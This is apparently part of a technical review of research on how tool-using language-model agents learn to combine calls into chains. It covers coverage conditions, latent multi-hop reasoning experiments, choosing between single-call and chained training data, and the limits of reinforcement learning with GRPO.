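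It is easier to infer skill at single calls from skill at chains. If a chain has one starting call and a mistake there ruins the task, a model that fails 10% of chains can get at most 10% of the starting calls wrong. He and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their training experiments, which the next section covers. But the argument applies only to calls that start chains, so it doesn't cover a tool such as the unit converter, which the travel agent uses only at the end.

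### Several calls ready at once

For the request "Put my arrival on the calendar and tell me the weather there", the calendar entry and the weather check are both ready to call once the flight lookup returns, so the decision context contains two calls. Single-call training never produces such a context, because each example has only one call to make. The share *q*ₖ of a two-call context is therefore zero for any tools and any number of examples. The bound no longer applies, so even a model with perfect single-call accuracy has no guarantee on such a task.

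Adding irrelevant tools to single-call training does not fill this gap, because it teaches the model to pick the right tool and ignore the wrong ones, whereas here both calls are right. The model has to make one and keep track of the other. If the harness accepts several calls in one reply, the model need not choose an order, but it must still identify both calls as ready. He and colleagues say the training data would have to include situations where several calls are ready, as requests for independent parallel calls do.

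Merging causes a different problem. Single-call training examples could supply both inputs to a call that merges two branches, but they may rarely contain the pairs of values that the branches produce. *C* can then be very large even though the tool appears many times in the training data.

### Every joint seen somewhere

Many new chains consist entirely of familiar links. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which a model can handle such chains. It divides what a model learns into skills, which are operations such as looking up a flight, and routing mechanisms, which determine where each result goes. For example, one routing mechanism passes only the first result to the third step, and another passes both the first and second results.

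Their condition is that every local arrangement in the new task has a "local witness", a training example where the same parts were combined in a compatible way. A new combination works if training showed every joint between its calls, even if it never showed the whole. For example, a model that has seen flight lookups feed weather checks, and weather checks feed the converter, has a witness for both joints of "What is the temperature in Fahrenheit where my flight lands?" But if a call merges two branches, the joint includes both inputs, and training must have shown them together.

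This condition is less demanding than a requirement to train on every chain. Five tools with five links allow only a few chains, but with hundreds of tools, chains far outnumber links. The condition does not depend on how often a joint appears in training, which the coverage factor measures. One example of a joint satisfies the condition, though a model may need many to learn the joint reliably.

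The theorem makes the strong assumption that a model has already learned the skills and routing mechanisms as separate parts. If weather checks in training always follow hotel lookups, a model can reproduce the training data perfectly by learning "hotel, then weather" as a single habit. Kong and colleagues prove that the parts can be recovered from worked solutions under certain conditions, one of which is that different choices leave different traces in the text. When a solution to 2(*x* + 3) = 14 continues with *x* + 3 = 7, for example, a reader can tell that the writer divided first. Even when the parts are learned separately, the theorem shows only that they fit together without contradiction, and it doesn't rule out ordinary mistakes at each step.

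It is also unclear when two links between tools count as the same. Suppose the training data lacks the flight-to-weather link but includes the hotel-to-weather link. A model that has learned "pass a city to the weather check" may already have seen the example it needs, while a model that has learned a separate routine for each pair of tools has not.

### Steps on the page and steps inside the network

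To produce each token (a word or part of a word), a language model runs the text so far through its layers once. It must work out any intermediate result that is not in the text within that pass. An agent that works call by call gets each intermediate result as text and can use it in the next call. Researchers study the harder case, where the intermediate result is not written down, by asking two-step questions and requiring an immediate answer. For example, given that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964, the model has to complete "Barack's wife was born in" without writing "Michelle".

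Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, trained a small model from scratch on invented facts of this kind and on two-step questions. Some facts appeared both alone and in two-step questions, and others appeared only alone. The model first memorised its training data. It then learned to answer new two-step questions built from facts it had already seen in other two-step questions. Later still, it could use a fact it had seen only alone as the first step of a question, but it never learned to use such a fact as the second step.

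To check the cause, Ye and colleagues kept some facts out of the second position in training while leaving them in the first. The model then failed the questions that needed those facts second, even though it had seen the facts many times. Its performance on other questions did not change.

The likely reason is that the two lookups happen in different layers. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) cites earlier research that found that lower layers work out the intermediate answer (here, Michelle) and upper layers use it to find the final one. A fact the model has learned only in isolation may not be available to the upper layers. In one experiment the paper cites, copying the internal state of a later layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of the questions that a pretrained model had failed.

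A model can represent the intermediate answer to a two-step question and still fail to answer the question. Ye and colleagues could read the intermediate answer from the model's internal state 92.1% of the time during the memorisation stage, when the model could not yet answer new two-step questions. It learned to answer them only as its internal states for the same intermediate answer became similar across different questions.

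Venuto and Venuto show that the right training data can remove the failure, at least in a small model. They trained a model on 200 invented entities and added a second copy of each single fact, with a meaningless placeholder in front so that the fact sat in the position of a second step. The model then learned to combine facts it had never seen in a two-step question. The method failed when they left out the extra copies of facts that already appeared in two-step questions, or when they removed the two-step questions. The model needed both some practice at combining facts and something to connect that practice to the other facts.

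Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, got a more discouraging result in ordinary English. They wrote biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with a friend and an enemy. A model that answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly answered only about 1% of questions that combined two facts, such as when someone's friend was born. They then added two-step training material about some of the people, trying nine formats. The best format raised accuracy to 76% on new questions about those people, but accuracy on everyone else stayed at 1–2%. The two studies are compatible, because Karmim and colleagues' model saw only ordinary biographies of the remaining people, while Venuto and Venuto also changed how their model saw the facts it had not practised combining.

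*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) also found that, for questions with two, three and four steps, the training data needed grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the number of layers needed grows linearly. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, answered at least 99.1% of single-step birth-year questions correctly. Only the largest reached about 50% on the two-step version, and most of the others were close to random guessing. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models including GPT-4o failed to combine two newly taught facts, although they could succeed when one of the facts was already common knowledge.

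The largest commercial models do better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt required immediate answers to questions such as which element has the atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right. Gemini 3 Pro got 46% of the two-step and 18% of the three-step questions right, and these scores rose to 60% and 34% when filler text, counting from 1 to 300, followed the question. Every model was at or near chance on four steps. Greenblatt could not turn off Gemini's written reasoning and had to work around it, so there is a small chance that some of its answers used hidden steps.

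In these experiments the models had to recall facts from training, whereas an agent has most of its facts in its context. Greenblatt also gave Claude Opus 4.5 a prompt containing a table of the possible answers for each step. When the problem and tables were repeated in the prompt, it answered all the two-step and three-step questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-step ones. An agent that reads each tool result before making the next call has an easier task still, since it only has to work out one step at a time.

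A nested plan is harder than working call by call because the model has to predict the form of each result. The model can use a placeholder for the intermediate value, which makes a plan easier in that respect than a two-step question. But in the flight question, it must still expect an airport code and add a call that converts the code to a city name. If it writes the plan directly, it has to make these inferences while generating the next call. A model that reasons in writing first can write them out, but it still can't see a result before a tool returns it. None of these experiments used tools, so we can only infer how far their results apply to plans.

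### Prompts that show the parts separately

A developer who can't retrain a model might instead put examples in the prompt, perhaps one for each tool. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* that examples of the separate skills can make it harder for a model to combine them. They tested 12 open models on nine tasks that each combined two simple operations on words. In one task, an asterisk means "replace each word with its opposite" and a hash sign means "swap the two words", so applying both to "Rich Humble" gives "Proud Poor".

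Each prompt mixed examples of the two separate operations with a few examples of the combined task. Adding combined examples raised accuracy, as expected, but adding examples of the separate operations generally lowered it. The average accuracy of Llama 13B, for instance, fell by 7.5% as the number of examples for each operation rose from 2 to 30.

The models often matched the question to one kind of example and carried out only that operation. The more examples of an operation the prompt contained, the more often a model performed only that operation. The symbols mattered more than the words around them. When Liu and colleagues changed the symbols in the combined examples and the question, adding more separate examples made little difference.

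Writing out the intermediate result in the combined examples did not remove the problem. In one case, a model correctly replaced both words with their opposites, then applied both operations again in the second step when it should only have swapped the words. Liu and colleagues got better results by labelling the steps in every example. An example of the opposites operation became steps one and two of a three-step solution, with question marks in place of the third. With 30 examples of each operation and two of the combined task, the 12 models averaged about 64% accuracy with plain examples, 67% with intermediate results written out, and 73% with labelled steps.

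Their theoretical analysis supports the same conclusion. If a learner treats the combined task as one unstructured whole, their bound on the number of combined examples it needs grows in proportion to the number of steps. If the learner knows which examples belong to which step, the bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

The word operations are artificial, and Liu and colleagues did not test the strongest models of the time, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current agents. Their advice is easy to follow, though. A prompt for a travel agent could include a worked flight-to-weather chain and label each single-call example with the step it illustrates.

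### Is the limit inherent?

In 2023, many researchers saw failures like these as evidence of a basic weakness in the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models. Dziri, Lu and colleagues tested this in *Faith and Fate* (2023) with long multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem on lists of numbers. They drew each problem as a graph of small computations, much like a dependency graph. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. The fine-tuned model was almost perfect on problems like those in training but failed on problems with deeper or wider graphs, even when its training examples spelled out every step. Training it far longer, at a cost of $50,000 for the version without written steps, didn't help.

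Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching pieces of the computation graph to pieces they had seen in training and had not learned the general method. They argued that transformers might be inherently limited on complex combinations.

The models in that study are long obsolete. One of them, GPT-4, got 9.7% of Greenblatt's two-step questions right, against 60% for Gemini 3 Pro. The fine-tuning relied entirely on imitation, and He and colleagues later found that reinforcement learning extends to longer problems better than imitation does (see the section on training by reward). An agent can also call a calculator instead of doing the multiplication itself. Dziri and colleagues' observation that success depends on which pieces of a graph appeared in training has held up better than their claim about inherent limits. The coverage factor and the local-witness condition are both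 more exact versions of that observation.

The strongest evidence against an inherent limit comes from Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They built families of tasks by choosing a few modules from a larger set, such as 3 out of 16, and trained standard networks on some of the combinations. Performance on the held-out combinations improved with more training tasks and larger networks. With 16 modules, large networks predicted the outputs of held-out tasks almost perfectly, with *R*² values of 0.95 to 1.00. This was true for six ways of describing the task to the network, including a sentence in plain language and a set of examples.

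They also prove that a network can represent every combination with a number of neurons that grows in proportion to the number of modules, whereas memorising every combination would take exponentially more. This may be why larger networks generalised when they could have memorised. The proof does not guarantee that training will find such a solution.

Scale helped only when every module appeared in the training data and no group of modules appeared only in combination with each other. Making a few modules especially common did not hurt performance, but making a few rare lowered it noticeably. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the amount and diversity of data separately for vision models and attributed generalisation to diversity, not to amount alone.

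Redhardt and colleagues' conditions are weaker than Kong and colleagues' in one important respect. Suppose training includes chains in which flight lookups feed the calendar, hotel lookups feed the calendar, and hotel lookups feed the weather check, but none in which flight lookups feed the weather check. The tools are all connected through shared partners, so the analogue of Redhardt and colleagues' condition holds. But if the flight-to-weather link counts as a separate joint, it has no local witness, and Kong and colleagues' theorem gives no guarantee.

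Redhardt and colleagues' success may not extend to chains of calls. Their main experiments add the modules together inside one network, so no module uses another's output, and most of the networks were simple feedforward ones. A chain also requires the step that Ye and colleagues found hardest, which is using a part in second position after training on it only in other positions.

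## Choosing training data: single calls or chains

A developer who wants an agent to handle chains can train it on single calls, chains or a mixture. Single calls are easier to produce, because a chain needs tools whose outputs fit together and a checked result at every step. But the coverage factor and the local-witness condition both suggest that single calls leave out situations that arise only inside chains. In most experiments, one chain teaches an agent more than the several single calls that could be produced on the same budget, and fairly short chains bring much of the benefit.

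The idea that a network can learn to combine by practising combination is older than tool calling. Lake and Baroni's networks failed on the new "jump" commands in 2017. In 2023, they reported in *Nature* that a network could generalise in a human-like, systematic way after meta-learning, in which it practises learning many small tasks.

### One skill, mixed skills and merged branches

He and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B with GRPO on five data structures: arrays, binary search trees, hash maps, heaps and Bloom filters (compact records of which items a set contains). One copy trained only on single operations, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero. Another trained only on sequences, such as that insertion followed by deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1. It was rewarded only if the final list, here [2, 5, 4, 3], was correct.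 Both copies trained on problems of length 5 to 10 and were tested on lengths up to 30. For sequences, length means both the starting size of the structure and the number of operations, so longer problems were harder in two ways.

The experiment used the three families of tasks described in the section on test design. On repeated insertions, both kinds of training made the model better at single insertions, but single-operation training improved it only slightly on sequences. When the tasks mixed insertions with deletions, single-operation training left the model close to its untrained level on sequences, however often the task switched between the two operations. The copy trained on sequences improved clearly on them and matched the other copy on single operations. Two other open models, OLMo-3-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, showed the same pattern on these mixed tasks.

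In the third family, segment trees, every copy was almost perfect on the separate skills, such as splitting a list or merging two summaries. On whole trees, the accuracy of the copy that had practised only separate skills soon fell to nearly zero as the lists grew. The copy trained on whole trees did much better, although its accuracy also dropped sharply with length.

Accumulated error accounts for some of that collapse. A tree over ten numbers takes 47 steps, two for each number and three for each of the nine merges. A model that gets 99% of steps right would build 62% of these trees correctly, but only 23% of trees over 30 numbers, which take 147 steps. The gap between the two copies on the same trees is better evidence that training on separate skills was not enough.

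He and colleagues trained both copies for the same number of steps, but the copy trained on sequences saw five to ten operations in each prompt while the other saw one. Some of the sequence-trained copy's advantage may come from this extra practice.

Sequence training also did not replace training on new skills. A model that had learned to build binary search trees improved only slightly on KD-trees, a related structure that splits points along a chosen dimension. Training on KD-trees directly helped much more. When a developer adds a tool, existing chains therefore probably won't make up for missing examples of that tool.

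He and colleagues also ran a small pilot with tool calls from BFCL, training on either 300 requests that each needed a single call or 300 "compound" requests that each needed several. Training on single calls did not carry over well to compound requests, while training on compound requests worked for both. But the compound requests came from BFCL's two parallel categories, whose calls are independent. The pilot therefore tested whether the model could make several calls in one reply, and did not directly test chains.

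### Functions practised alone and in chains

Kong and colleagues studied how well a model combines functions in ways it has never seen. They used 24 string-transforming functions and ten routes, or ways of passing results between functions. Llama 3.1 8B received an expression such as *f*₇(*f*₁₁(*x*), *f*₃(*x*)) with a short string for *x*, and had to work out the result. Kong and colleagues define an expression's depth as the number of functions in it, even where some of them could run in parallel.

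They first fine-tuned the model on correct worked solutions at depth three. Then they gave it 300 steps of RL, either on single functions or on depth-three expressions, with a reward only for the correct final string. These were the results on new combinations at depth four:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 4.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then RL on single functions | 14.8% |
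| Fine-tuning, then RL on depth-three chains | 42.6% |

Practice on chains also taught the separate functions. A model that had seen only depth-three expressions in both stages scored about 44 percentage points higher on single functions than a model that had stopped after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on worked solutions of depths two and three also gave better results than fine-tuning on single functions, both on new combinations and even on single functions.

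Kong and colleagues then removed eight of the 24 functions from the RL stage, along with every chain that used them, and accuracy on those chains fell. Restoring the functions as single-call examples recovered some of the loss but did little for deeper chains. Restoring them inside chains recovered much more. Adding the single-call examples to the fine-tuning stage instead of the RL stage hardly helped. Removing one of the ten routes had a similar effect, and adding back short chains that used the missing route recovered more of the loss than adding back longer ones.

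These results can guide the choice of data for fine-tuning and RL. Kong and colleagues tried four arrangements: the RL combinations were all in the fine-tuning data, included all the fine-tuning combinations and more, partly overlapped with them, or shared none with them. All four gave similar accuracy on combinations the model had seen. On new combinations, the model did best when the two stages shared none and worst when the fine-tuning data already contained every RL combination.

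The fine-tuning data still has to include every function. When Kong and colleagues left four functions out of fine-tuning but used all 24 in RL, accuracy on new depth-three combinations was 36%, against 55% with full coverage. Accuracy on familiar depth-three combinations barely differed, at 96% and 98%, so testing only familiar chains would not have revealed the problem. They advise using fine-tuning to show every function in at least one chain, and RL to practise different combinations of the same functions.

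These gains may not be as large for tool use. The prompts never defined the functions, so the model had to remember from training what *f*₇ does and then apply it in its own reasoning. An agent can read a tool's schema, and the tool does the computing. Part of the gain from chain practice in this experiment may have come from better recall and execution of functions, which are less of a problem for an agent.

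### The same number of steps, spent differently

*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, November 2026) comes closer to comparing datasets under a fixed budget. It introduces Atom-Task, in which a model applies operations to a sequence of Greek letters. The five operations reverse the sequence, swap letters in fixed pairs, double every letter, remove repeats and move the first letter to the end. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on three datasets with about 5,000 steps each: 5,000 single-step examples, 1,666 three-step examples, or a mixture of 833 three-step and 500 five-step examples. In every worked solution, the model wrote out the result of each step.

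| Training data | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Three-step chains | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three- and five-step chains | 100% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |

With the same number of steps to learn from, the model did far better on long tasks when those steps came in chains. The model trained on single steps still solved 91.8% of three-step tasks, although it had seen no chains in training. That score implies a success rate of about 97% per step. At that rate, the model would have solved 77% of the nine-step tasks, but it solved only 22%. The model trained on three-step chains also became less reliable on longer tasks, though much less so. Doubling the letters makes the sequence longer, so some later steps are harder, which could explain part of the decline in both models.

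Written intermediate results made a large difference. When the training examples gave only the final answer, the model trained on three-step chains solved 76% of three-step tasks but only 5% of nine-step ones. According to *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026), models that work step by step also need training on fewer combinations than models that answer directly, because the intermediate outputs give them extra information. An agent that works call by call already has these outputs in its context.

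Liang and colleagues also tested whether a model could use an operation in chains after practising it only alone. They trained on 4,000 single steps and 1,000 chains, and kept one operation out of all the chains. Accuracy on nine-step tasks ranged from 67% when the held-out operation was doubling to 87% when it was reversal. If the operations in the test tasks were chosen evenly at random, only about 13% of nine-step tasks would lack the held-out operation, so the model must have used it successfully in many chains.

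Kong and colleagues got much less from single examples of their missing functions. One likely reason is that each step of an Atom-Task solution states the remaining operations and the current sequence, so a single-step example looks almost exactly like one step of a chain. When Liang and colleagues removed this information from the worked solutions, average accuracy fell from 85% to 68% on seven-step tasks, but by only about one percentage point on three-step tasks. Atom-Task also had five simple operations instead of 24, and the model learned them by imitation, without RL.

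### Making a single example look like a later step

If format explains part of the problem, a developer might improve single examples without collecting chains of calls. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought*, with a method they call Composable Chains-of-Thought. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In ordinary training on single tasks, this reasoning always comes straight after the question. In a combined task, the model has to write the reasoning for the second skill after the reasoning for the first, which it has never practised.

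Their remedy was to put filler between the question and the worked solution in some training examples, with special tags marking the filler as an earlier step and the solution as a later one. Filler made of random letters worked best, better than more realistic text. At test time, the program running the model adds the first tag, lets the model reason, then adds the next tag so that the model continues with another skill.

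In one task, Qwen2.5-7B had to find the next letter of the alphabet and multiply using that letter's numeric code. After ordinary training on the two skills, it solved 3.6% of the combined problems, and none of its answers used both skills. Adding filler to the training data raised accuracy to 96.3%, and 99% of answers used both skills. On two other pairs of text skills, the gain was only about two percentage points. When Yin and colleagues trained a separate model for each skill and merged the models, accuracy on one pair fell from 54.8% to 19.2%. Accuracy on combinations of three text skills rose from 82.3% to 86.7%.

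Training on a few hundred combined examples often raised accuracy more than the filler did. Yin and colleagues had the trained models attempt up to 500 combined problems, then fine-tuned them on the solutions with correct answers. On one pair, this raised accuracy from 63.3% to 86.9% with filler and from 60.9% to 82.1% without it. On another, both versions reached 88–89%. The filler may therefore add little when a developer can get a few hundred checked chains.

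For a tool-using agent, the equivalent of filler would be a history of unrelated calls before each single-call example. The model would then practise checking the weather late in a conversation as well as at the beginning. This would probably take little extra work, but it would not teach the model to take the city for the weather check from a flight record. Yin and colleagues' method also requires the program to know in advance how many skills a problem needs, and an agent usually has to find that out as it works.

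### Chains that made a model worse

In at least one experiment on real tool data, training on chains gave worse results than training on single calls. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, trained copies of Qwen3-4B with RL on either about 700 single-turn examples or about 700 multi-turn conversations. The model scored 22.7% on the multi-turn part of BFCL before this training, 20.2% after single-turn training and 15.9% after multi-turn training.

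The researchers suspect that the conversations were of poor quality, with errors and ambiguities that built up over the turns. They also measured each training set's similarity to the benchmark and found it low. A later multi-turn set, more carefully filtered and closer to the benchmark, did improve performance.

The comparison used a single training run for each kind of data, and the two sets differed in more than format. The researchers had removed the single-turn examples that the model could already solve every time, but had not filtered the conversations this way. A multi-turn conversation also may not contain a chain, because a user can ask for something unrelated in each turn. Adding a few instructions to the system prompt also raised the untrained model's score from 22.9% to 37.5%, a much larger change than either kind of training produced.

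Poor data does not always do this much damage. Liang and colleagues corrupted 20% of the steps in their Atom-Task training data by deleting or scrambling parts of them, and accuracy stayed about the same. But random errors are easy to average out. A program that generates tool conversations and regularly takes the city from the wrong record repeats the same mistake across examples. Before adding more chains, a developer should run the existing ones and check that each argument comes from the right result.

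### How deep the training chains should be

The Atom-Task results support including some chains longer than three steps. Moving half of the three-step budget to five-step chains raised accuracy on nine-step tasks from 79% to 90%, even though each five-step chain used at most two different operations. But longer chains take more resources to produce, and a mistake at any step can spoil the whole example.

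Liang and colleagues' theory gives a rough idea of how the cost grows. One part of their bound on a chain's error comes from having limited training data. If a chain has *T* steps and there are *n* training examples for each step, that part grows in proportion to √(*T*/*n*). This is slower than adding up a separate error for each step, because one model learns from the examples of all the steps together. With a fixed total of *N* examples, however, each step gets only *N*/*T* of them, and the term becomes

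√(*T* ÷ (*N*/*T*)) = *T*/√*N*.

Keeping this part of the bound the same at twice the depth would then take four times as many examples. The bound is a worst case, so a real model may need far fewer.

Greater depth can also require skills that single tasks do not involve, such as keeping track of intermediate values. *h1* (2025) describes a way to train these skills by joining simple problems so that one answer feeds the next, and lengthening the chains in stages. It splits the reliability of each step in a long task into two factors, one for how often the model can solve that problem alone and one for the skills that only longer chains exercise. If the second factor shrinks with length, accuracy can collapse even when the model almost never fails a single problem, as happened to the model trained on single steps in Atom-Task.

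Developers could sensibly start by training mostly at depths two to four and adding some chains about as deep as the agent's typical real tasks. Kong and colleagues' 42.6% at depth four came from a model trained at depth three, so even one extra step can leave a large gap.

### A data plan for 24 tools

Suppose an agent has 24 tools, and any tool's output could feed any tool, including itself. There are then 24 × 24 = 576 possible chains of two calls, 24 × 24 × 24 = 13,824 chains of three, and 331,776 chains of four.

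A chain of depth three contains two links between calls, so 288 chains would be enough to cover all 576 pairs once. This is possible because the pairs can be arranged in one long sequence, each starting with the tool that ended the previous one, and the sequence cut into pieces of two links. If the model needed 70 examples of each pair, 20,160 chains would supply them. Seventy examples of every triple would take 967,680 chains.

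Most pairs of tools make no sense, which further reduces the number of training examples needed. In the travel example, five of the 25 ordered pairs were plausible. At the same rate, 24 tools would have about 115 plausible links, and each tool would feed about 4.8 others on average. There would be about 550 plausible chains of depth three and about 61,000 of depth six, because each extra call multiplies the number of chains by about 4.8. The number of links would stay at about 115 at any depth.

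Experiments outside tool calling support covering pairs first. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) tested a robot on 64 tasks, which combine three choices with four options each. Sixteen of these tasks include every pair of options exactly once. A model trained on those 16 succeeded on 78.2% of unseen tasks, compared with an overall rate of 78.6% after training on all 64. Small training sets that included every option but not every pair gave poor results. In image generation, *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports that training on more distinct combinations of skills helped more than training on more images of each combination. So a developer should probably add missing links between calls before more examples of common ones.

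Suppose now that the budget is 12,000 calls, and that the developer holds out 15 of the 115 links for testing. One way to spend it on the remaining 100 links is this:

| Training data | Tasks | Calls | Links practised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single calls, 100 for each tool | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |
| Chains of depth two | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Chains of depth three | 1,200 | 3,600 | 2,400 |
| One call feeding two, which both feed a fourth | 500 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
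| Chains of depth five | 400 | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| Total | 5,500 | 12,000 | 7,000 |

This gives each link about 70 examples. Atom-Task gives a rough idea of how well a model does with that many. If its three-step chains used the five operations evenly, the full set contained each ordered pair about 133 times. Training on half of the set, or about 67 examples of each pair, gave 98% on three-step tasks and 80% on seven-step tasks. Training on a tenth of it, or about 13 examples of each pair, gave 92% and 59%. More examples per link would therefore help mainly with longer chains. Real tools have longer and messier outputs than Atom-Task's strings of Greek letters, so they may need more examples.

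The single calls should use the formats that other tools produce, such as airport codes for the weather check. The branching tasks are included because single-call examples never contain two calls that are ready to run at the same time. The rest of the split is a judgement, and a developer could move money from the single calls to the chains if the model already handles every tool well.

If the developer plans to use both fine-tuning and RL, Kong and colleagues' results suggest giving them different chains. They kept whole combinations separate between the two stages, but not individual links. Fine-tuning might therefore include a chain from flight lookup to weather check to unit converter, while RL includes one from flight lookup to weather check to email. Every tool should appear in a fine-tuning chain. Neither stage may include the 15 held-out links, or the test will no longer show whether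 the model can combine calls in a new way.

### When pairs are not enough

When two branches merge, the joint includes both inputs, so there are more joints to cover. With 24 tools, there are 13,824 possible groups of two sources and one receiving tool, the same as the number of triples. Far fewer will be plausible, but a developer may have to choose the most common ones and accept gaps elsewhere.

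The same pair of tools can also form different joints. A flight lookup usually returns one flight, with one city to pass on, while a hotel search may return 30 hotels, and the agent then has to pick one or call the next tool for each. *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) describes a training set of 1,781 tasks built on government data services, with about four calls per task. In 81.2% of the chained calls, one result led to many possible inputs, with a median of 27. The share was below 5% in the earlier datasets the paper examined. A developer who counted only pairs of tool names would think such a joint was covered when the model had practised only the easier one-result form, so it is better to list "one result" and "many results" as separate joints.

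A call sometimes needs the result of an earlier call that does not come immediately before it. To answer "What is the temperature in Fahrenheit where my flight lands, and does it land before noon there?", an agent looks up the flight, checks the weather and converts the temperature before it uses the arrival time from the flight record. Kong and colleagues treated such links as something to learn separately, and accuracy fell when RL training left one out. Short chains were best at restoring the lost accuracy, so a developer can start with three-call examples in which the last call needs the first call's result.

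A choice may also depend on calls that come much later. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The model learned to solve whole families of patterns left out of training, and some puzzles with more numbers than it had practised on, but its success depended on the structure of the solution. The researchers suspect the main obstacle is looking ahead, since the right first operation depends on what the later ones will require. A travel-booking agent has a similar problem if it must choose a flight that leaves time for a train it has not yet looked up. Practising the flight-to-train link does not teach it to check the timetable before booking.

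A developer can check whether pairs are enough for an agent by testing it on longer chains made only of links it has practised. If the scores stay near the independence baseline, the remaining budget is best used for more pairs or more examples of the weak ones. If the scores fall well below it, the developer should look at which chains fail. The training data needs more merging examples if chains fail where branches merge, and deeper chains if failures become more common as chains get longer.

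## Training by reward: what it can teach and how to score a chain

Most experiments on training data favour chains over single calls, but a model trained by reinforcement learning (RL) learns only from its own attempts, so if it never gets a chain right, it never earns the reward for a right answer. Worked examples avoid this problem. Researchers disagree about whether reward can teach a model to combine skills it has never combined, or only makes it more reliable at combinations it already sometimes gets right. The answer affects how many worked chains a developer needs before RL begins and how to score the attempts.

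### Why reward may only reweight old answers

*Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (Ni, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on what RL can do under two assumptions. An attempt earns 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training subtracts a penalty equal to a constant β times the KL divergence, which measures how much the trained model's probabilities differ from the starting model's.

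Let *Q* be the starting model's chance of answering a given prompt correctly. The best trade-off between reward and penalty multiplies the probability of each response by *e* to the power (reward ÷ β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The multiplier is 1 for wrong responses and *a* = *e*^(1/β) for right ones. Right responses then have a total weight of *aQ* and wrong ones a total weight of 1 − *Q*, so

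*P*(correct after training) = *aQ* ÷ (1 − *Q* + *aQ*)

If *a* is 100, training raises a starting chance of 0.1% to about 9%, 1% to 50%, and 10% to about 92%. The gain is largest for a starting chance of about 9%. A starting chance of zero stays at zero, however long training lasts.

Language models rarely give a response zero probability, but Ni and colleagues point out that the probability can be extremely small. If a correct answer needs 20 particular tokens and each has a 10% chance, the whole answer has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. With *a* at 100, training could raise that to at most 10⁻¹⁸.

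How much this matters in practice depends on β. An *a* of 100 corresponds to a β of about 0.22, which is a strong penalty. In their experiments on combining skills, Ni and colleagues used a β of 0.005, which gives *a* 87 digits. In theory, that would raise even a chance of 10⁻²⁰ to near certainty.

The harder limit is that the model has to produce a right answer by chance. GRPO compares attempts at the same prompt, so the model learns nothing from a prompt when every attempt earns the same reward. Several of the studies in this section used eight attempts per prompt. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, 57% of prompts would produce at least one right answer, but with a 0.1% chance, fewer than 1% would.

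The theorem also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for every prompt. Training on easy chains can therefore make the model more likely to solve harder ones it has never solved. Whether this happens with new combinations has to be tested experimentally.

### Models that had only repeated one operation

Ni and colleagues trained small models of about 45 million parameters from scratch on strings of five characters. One operation replaced each character according to a fixed table, and the other moved the first character to the end. The 67 million pretraining examples contained only tasks that applied the same operation twice. Each model then received 2,000 worked examples of the same kind and a short period of RL.

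The models scored 0% on tasks that used one operation and then the other, and RL did not help, even when it included those mixed tasks. When mixed pairs made up 2.5% of the pretraining data, accuracy on them was 75% before RL. RL then added up to 6 points for one order of the operations and up to 10 for the other.

The pretraining data was unusually unhelpful because it paired each operation only with itself. Larger networks did not overcome this kind of gap in Redhardt and colleagues' experiments. The number of mixed examples that solved the problem was also large in absolute terms, at about 1.7 million. The RL stage lasted 60 steps and allowed at most about 31,000 attempts, so a model with a one-in-a-million chance of success per attempt would probably never have found a right answer.

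RL can sometimes raise a model's accuracy from 0%. In the same paper, models pretrained only on two-step and three-step tasks scored 0% on one-step tasks, and RL on one-step tasks then raised their accuracy by about 6 points. Ni and colleagues explain that the longer tasks already included the single step.

### RL on pairs of functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) conclude in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that RL can teach a model to combine skills. They used 25 functions that transform strings and gave them meaningless names, so the model could not guess from the names what the functions did. Kong and colleagues later reused 24 of these functions.

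Training had two stages. In the first, Llama 3.1 8B saw the definition of each function and wrote out solutions. The researchers kept the correct ones, removed the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the result (rejection fine-tuning), so that it had to recall what each function did from its name. In the second stage, they trained it with GRPO on single functions, on pairs, or on both, and rewarded only a correct final string. The test functions were different from those used in the training pairs, and the model had seen them only in the first stage.

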